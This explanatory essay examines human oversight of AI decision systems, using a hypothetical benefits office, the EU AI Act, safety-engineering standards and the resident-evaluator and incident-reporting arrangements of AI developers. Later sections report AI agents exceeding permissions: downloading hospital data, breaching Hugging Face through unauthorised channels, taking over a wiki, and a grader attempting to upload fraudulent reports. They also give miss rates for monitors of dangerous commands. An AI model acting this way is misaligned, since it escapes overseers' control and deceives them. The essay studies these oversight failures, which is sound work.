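Breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits have an advantage over other measures because they still work when a supervisor's judgement in the moment is poor. A prompt such as "What would change your mind?" depends on a tired official thinking about it. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so companies competing for users may be reluctant to build them.

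Planted errors are especially useful to an office with a good model, because 6 real mistakes a month are too few to show how alert the officials are. Suppose the managers add 30 false recommendations a month and the officials catch 24. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%. At an hour each, the planted files take up 5% of the review hours. The test also gives the officials practice, because each sees about six wrong recommendations a month instead of one. But the managers would have to keep planting errors, since the estimate would not apply to officials who had gone back to seeing one a month.

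### A legal duty to supervise

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
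- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

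These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

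Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the invented office were in the EU, had installed its model in 2026 and had left the design largely unchanged, Article 14 might not apply to it until the 2030 deadline.

The list in Article 14 covers Sheridan's monitoring and intervening well. It does not limit how many decisions one person may supervise, or require that person to find out which decisions were wrong. The office could train its officials about automation bias and give them an override button, but still allow them only 12 minutes per claim.

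Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, criticised such duties while the AI Act was still a proposal. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and similar documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. His first criticism is that most evidence shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more detention. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

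He also argues that the duty makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In the invented office, the official who had 12 minutes would have signed the denial, even though the managers set the threshold that left so little time.

However, Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of its errors. This suggests that some oversight arrangements work, and that an agency should have to show that its own does. Green similarly proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight is effective, and then obtain public approval. Results from planted errors would be suitable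 evidence. Regulators could also ask for these results to give substance to the word "effectively" in Article 14.

Green and Anthropic both doubt that a person's approval is enough. Anthropic, which sells agents, wants regulators to accept forms of supervision other than approving each action, while Green wants governments to give up some algorithms if nobody can show that supervision works.

### Choosing a form of supervision

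The best arrangement depends mainly on how many decisions there are, whether people can undo a mistake, and whether a supervisor can recognise one in the time available.

| Design | In the invented office | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | An official signs every denial | Few decisions with grave effects | Approval becomes a habit as numbers grow |
| Approve plans | Managers approve the rules for a month's denials | Work with many small steps | The system may not follow the plan, or the plan may omit the harmful detail |
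| Watch and interrupt | An official watches denials go out and stops suspicious ones | Slow or reversible actions with visible signs of trouble | The supervisor loses track, or the harm comes first |
| Audit afterwards | Officials recheck a random sample | Frequent decisions that the office can correct | It finds harm only after it has happened |
| Supervise an automated checker | A program screens denials, and officials examine what it blocks and a sample of what it allows | Very large numbers of similar actions | Harm that the checker misses looks like normal operation |

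The planted-command study is a strong argument against approving each of hundreds of routine actions. It is a much weaker argument against approving a few important ones, as the office would if officials had an hour or more for each denial. Approving plans seems to engage people more, but a supervisor who approves a plan still needs a way to check whether the system followed it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw record of its actions.

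An automated checker resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, but nobody has verified it to the same standard. It therefore needs its own supervision, which must include reviewing a sample of the actions it allows. Handing control back to a person also needs care. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By then the user may have paid little attention for hours, although a run of blocked actions is at least a clear sign that something is wrong.

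The invented office could combine several designs within its 600 hours. Officials could spend 450 hours on the 300 claims that the model recommends denying. That is 90 minutes per claim, enough time to reach a view before seeing the recommendation. Another 100 hours would go to random rechecks and the last 50 to planted errors. The office would then have to pay the other 300 flagged claims without a full review. Some of that money would go to people who are not entitled to it, and the ministry would have to accept the loss or provide more officials.

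## Comparison with established safety-critical practice

After the managers of the hypothetical benefits office divide up its 600 review hours, they still have to convince the ministry and the claimants that the arrangement works. The aviation, chemical, nuclear power and medical device industries have long dealt with this problem. In all four, the operator or manufacturer must produce evidence of safety before the system starts and for as long as it runs.

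### What the older industries require

An operating envelope is the range of conditions in which someone has shown a system to be safe. An aircraft's flight manual gives limits on speed, weight and altitude. An American nuclear plant's licence includes limiting conditions, such as a minimum number of working emergency pumps. If the plant falls short, its operators must repair the fault within a stated time or shut the reactor down. A medical device has an intended use, and the manufacturer's evidence covers only that use.

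Several layers of protection keep a fault from becoming an accident. In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps a tank's pressure down. If it fails, an alarm calls an operator. If the operator does nothing, an automatic system cuts off the feed, and if that fails too, a spring-loaded valve releases the pressure. A layer counts only if it still works after the others have failed, so engineers give the automatic shutdown its own sensor and valve.

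An emergency valve may sit unused for years, so staff close it at fixed intervals to check that it moves. This is called a proof test, and drills test people in the same way. Reactor operators in the United States hold personal licences and requalify at least every two years. American plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must review any change to equipment or procedures in writing beforehand, unless it only replaces a part with an equivalent one.

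Pilots and mechanics can report their own mistakes to a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is separate from both the airline and the regulator, so it can criticise either.

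| Practice | Established example | AI deployments in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Limits in a flight manual or reactor licence | Usage policies and safety frameworks, though a general-purpose model will attempt almost any task |
| Independent layers | Separate sensor and valve for emergency shutdown | Filters, monitors, restricted environments and human review, which may share a model, a policy or a budget |
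| Proof tests and drills | Closing an emergency valve at fixed intervals | Occasional attacks by outside testers on developers' monitoring |
| Licensed operators | Pilots, reactor operators | No general licence; EU law will require trained overseers for many high-risk uses from December 2027 |
| Control of changes | Written review before a plant alters equipment | Mostly the developer's decision; formal plans for some medical devices |
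| Confidential reporting | NASA's scheme for aviation | Company channels, and legal protection for some whistleblowers |
| Independent investigation | National Transportation Safety Board | Mostly outside experts whom the developer invites |

AI deployments have some version of nearly every established safety-critical practice, but they mostly lack a required level of performance and an outsider with the power to stop the system when it falls short.

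### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises too high. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function used no more than once a year, the level depends on how often it fails when needed, and for one used more often, on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Rare use: chance of failing when needed | Frequent use: dangerous failures |
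|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million hours |

How often staff test a valve affects its level as much as how well it is built. If a valve seizes at random at a rate of *λ* a year and staff test it every *T* years, its average chance of being stuck when needed is about *λ* × *T* ÷ 2. A valve that seizes once a century on average has a 0.5% chance of being stuck when needed if staff test it every year, which meets level 2. If they test it every ten years, the chance is 5% and it meets only level 1.

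The nearest equivalent for AI is a test attack on a developer's monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two of its own in *Updates*. In one, published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring. In the other, published in October, METR and a researcher from another organisation carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both were real tests of a safeguard and found new weaknesses, but neither company is legally required to repeat them every year or to reach a set score.

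In the study of planted commands, for example, the human testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the automated check missed 11%, so neither meets even level 1. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.864 × 0.11, or about 9.5%, and together they would narrowly pass. But their errors were related. Both missed the same 110 of the 1,053 commands (10.4%), so together they narrowly fail. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below the level 1 limit.

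Even this comparison is generous, because the limit of 1 in 10 applies to functions that are rarely needed. If an agent issues one dangerous command a week and its safeguards miss a tenth of them, the safeguards fail once every ten weeks, or every 1,680 hours. That is about 60 times the failure rate that level 1 allows for a function in frequent use.

A low miss rate alone would also not earn a level. The figures in the standard mainly concern hardware that wears out or breaks at random. Software faults are not random in that way, so the standard also prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking software. Nobody can write down in advance everything a language model should do, which makes those methods hard to apply. A miss rate measured on planted commands is also weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying until a command gets through.

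Engineers assume that some share of failures, often between 1% and 10%, will disable two similar devices at once. Two devices that each fail 1 time in 100 would fail together 1 time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but about 1 time in 1,700 if 5% of the failures had a common cause.

Several common causes could make AI safeguards fail together. In the system that Carlucci and colleagues describe, one set of policies determines the agent's permissions, the code review requirements and the monitor's alert thresholds, so an outdated policy weakens all three. Another common cause is using one AI model to judge another. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission. The model that graded its work did not consistently flag this. In October, another grading model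 tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. A developer should therefore measure how often the agent's checker fails in the same cases as the other safeguards.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a safeguard has a chance *p* of failing in each trial. The chance that it does not fail in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After *n* trials without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

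It takes about 30 clean trials to support a failure rate below 1 in 10, and about 3,000 to support one below 1 in 1,000. A single failure raises the second figure to about 4,700. The trials must resemble real use, and someone must be able to recognise a failure. In the invented office, a month without appeals from claimants does not count as a month of clean trials. Kroll and colleagues call this a blindness in all studies of risk reduction, because an observed problem proves a failure but the absence of observed problems does not prove safety.

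Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Under the same rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Manufacturers therefore have to use the system's design, including separate channels and prescribed development methods, as well as tests, to argue that it is safe.

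### When the model changes

A record without failures is evidence only about the version of the system that produced it. If the managers of the invented office want to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 denial letters goes out without an official's review, they need ten months without a failure at 300 denials a month. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, they will have only 1,800 letters for each version, enough to show a rate below 1 in 600. The count then restarts, because the new version may send letters in circumstances where the old one waited for review.

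They can avoid this by moving the safeguard outside the model. A print queue that holds every letter until an official has reviewed the file works the same way whatever the model does. Its operating record still applies after a model update, provided that the update can't alter the queue or the record of the review.

Small changes can matter as much as new models. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which a wrongly formatted data update to a security product stopped a large share of the world's computers. Carlucci and colleagues list a mismatch between a model's safeguards and its abilities as a separate hazard. They propose that a developer detect such a mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover. A new model would then start with fewer permissions than its predecessor, and the developer would add the rest once they were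 justified.

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has an arrangement for software that changes often. Normally a manufacturer must seek fresh permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since a change in the law in 2022, it can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's guidance for AI, the plan has three parts:

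- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control those risks

Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without asking again. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

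A plan for the invented office might allow the supplier to retrain the model every quarter on audited claims. Before each release, officials would recheck 390 of the new version's proposed denials, and the managers would reject the version if 13 or more were wrong. Switching to a different kind of model, or using the model for a different benefit, would need the ministry's approval.

This approach keeps the benefit of earlier review without assuming that old test results apply to new software. It suits a manufacturer that controls its own model. An office that rents a general-purpose model may not know in advance what the supplier will change, so it would first need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes. The plans are also too new for anyone to know whether patients do better under them.

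### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these practices can be formally in place and still fail. Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The aircraft had two such sensors, but the program acted on one at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the program could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment it gave the regulator did not fully reflect this change. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The pilots held the proper licences, but their manuals did not explain the program. The regulator had also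 delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees.

Kroll and colleagues use the case to show how commercial incentives can undermine safety work. They report that Boeing cited the program's successful use in a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version differed in important ways, including its use of two sensors. A supplier who tells the invented office that its model has worked well for another benefit makes the same kind of argument.

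Accident investigation worked better than certification had. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, regulators grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and the US regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised program compares both sensors, and pilots now train for the program's failure. But in the 132 days between the two crashes, Boeing and the US regulator mainly reminded pilots of an existing procedure while Boeing worked on a software fix.

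### Lessons that AI has not learned

Kroll and colleagues identify six conditions that have contributed to past disasters and that they also find in AI development.

| Condition | Past example | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Engineers' warnings about cold weather did not stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
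| Bad incentives | Boeing cut back safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after cutting safety work from its overhaul | Talk of a race, and trial versions that become infrastructure |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a worrying test | Findings about harm go through lawyers and publicists |
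| Safe parts in an unsafe whole | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Filters and guard models take the place of governance |
| Passing blame down | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed a woman | A "human in the loop" takes responsibility for the system's mistakes |

These examples all ended badly, so they cannot show how often organisations with the same faults avoid disaster. They are more useful for deciding where to look for faults.

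Kroll and colleagues are sceptical of remedies that an organisation can adopt without giving anyone more power. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate has little effect if colleagues see the criticism as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. Documentation can also become an expensive formality. Kroll and colleagues prefer traceability, the ability to connect a system's behaviour to the requirements and decisions behind it. Software tools record every change to the code automatically, but the reasons for changing a goal are usually recorded only in scattered notes. In the invented office, a traceable denial would include a record of the model's version, the threshold, and who set that threshold and why.

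Kroll and colleagues' most useful positive example comes from the software industry itself, where large online platforms use site reliability engineering to keep their services running. Managers agree beforehand how much downtime they will accept, and if a service exceeds this "error budget", its developers delay new features. Senior managers can usually overrule this, but doing so is deliberately made difficult. The invented office could treat its limit of 20 wrongful denials the same way, and accept no new version of the model in any month after an audit showed that it had exceeded the limit. Kroll and colleagues note that the method works because leaders commit in advance, and that it accepts some failures, whereas safety engineering tries to eliminate them.

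They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and look for the causes of harm in whole systems. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 only partly supports them. OpenAI reports that its models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet, so the behaviour of one component mattered a great deal. But OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Forlini reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested automated graders had rewarded cheating in earlier training, so investigators need to examine both the model and the organisation.

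Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, will be as useful for AI as it has been in other industries. They ask whether the method must change for systems that learn from examples and have no full written specification, and whether translating social harms into the language of safety engineering leaves too much out. They also worry that people will mistake a detailed analysis for proof that a system is safe. Some researchers add that every new control makes a system more complex and so creates new ways for it to fail. Kroll and colleagues follow Leveson's answer, which is to derive each control from an explicit model of the system and to remove the hazard where possible.

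Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an AI developer without changing the method, but nobody has shown that AI developers have fewer accidents after using it.

### Resident evaluators

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had moved into its offices. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the staff have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

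According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The expertise includes recognising when a test has failed because the model was only pretending to behave well. Anthropic compares its use of evaluators inside the company to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. It also reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the evaluators' work.

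The main difference between bank examiners and METR's resident evaluators at Anthropic is authority. A bank does not choose its examiners or decide whether they may stay, and the agency that sends them can order the bank to make changes. Anthropic chose METR and can decide how long the arrangement lasts. In a control loop, the evaluators would be sensors but not actuators, because they may discover that nobody can pause a model quickly, which an outsider could not establish from public documents, but cannot pause it themselves.

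OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside assessors access like that of employees. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out narrower terms:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
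- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of some of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that remain internal.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can choose which employees some of the assessors meet. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection.

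According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors will see some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that this is a first phase. The agreements give outsiders a chance to find serious faults, but each assessor can look only where the agreed scope allows, so the agreements are closer to four commissioned studies than to a resident inspection.

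Evaluators need enough time as well as access. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes that nobody accessed sensitive information.

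### Reporting incidents

OpenAI has published individual cases of misbehaviour since 16 September 2026 under a voluntary scheme described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any employee can flag a case and ask for it to become public, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge its assumptions. By 16 October, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases.

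Like other incident databases, the page does not show how often such faults occur, as OpenAI warns. It also depends on the company noticing them. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, weeks later. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it because the company did not consider it a security incident.

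Collecting incident reports from several companies only partly helps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades cases by severity, but METR cannot rule out much worse cases that companies withheld or never detected.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and that OpenAI says it is being singled out for a problem every major developer has found. The complaint also cites more than 80 losses of control over agents in tests, which OpenAI had itself disclosed to the state's lawyers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

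The counts of 80 and 19 cases may use different definitions and dates, so the gap between them does not prove concealment. But a company that sees its own reports quoted in a lawsuit has a reason to write fewer of them. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting people who report honest mistakes, while still investigating accidents and crimes. AI developers have no equivalent arrangement with regulators.

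Some incident reporting is compulsory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and hurts nobody may fall outside it.

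The European Union's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report them without undue delay, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers. A voluntary code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that decide eligibility for benefits, will also have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. In practice, this second duty will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027, when the main rules for them take effect.

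These deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so they do not address slow detection, which caused much of the delay in the Medicare case. Three of the four cases OpenAI added to its page in October happened in June, but the company did not learn of them until August or September.
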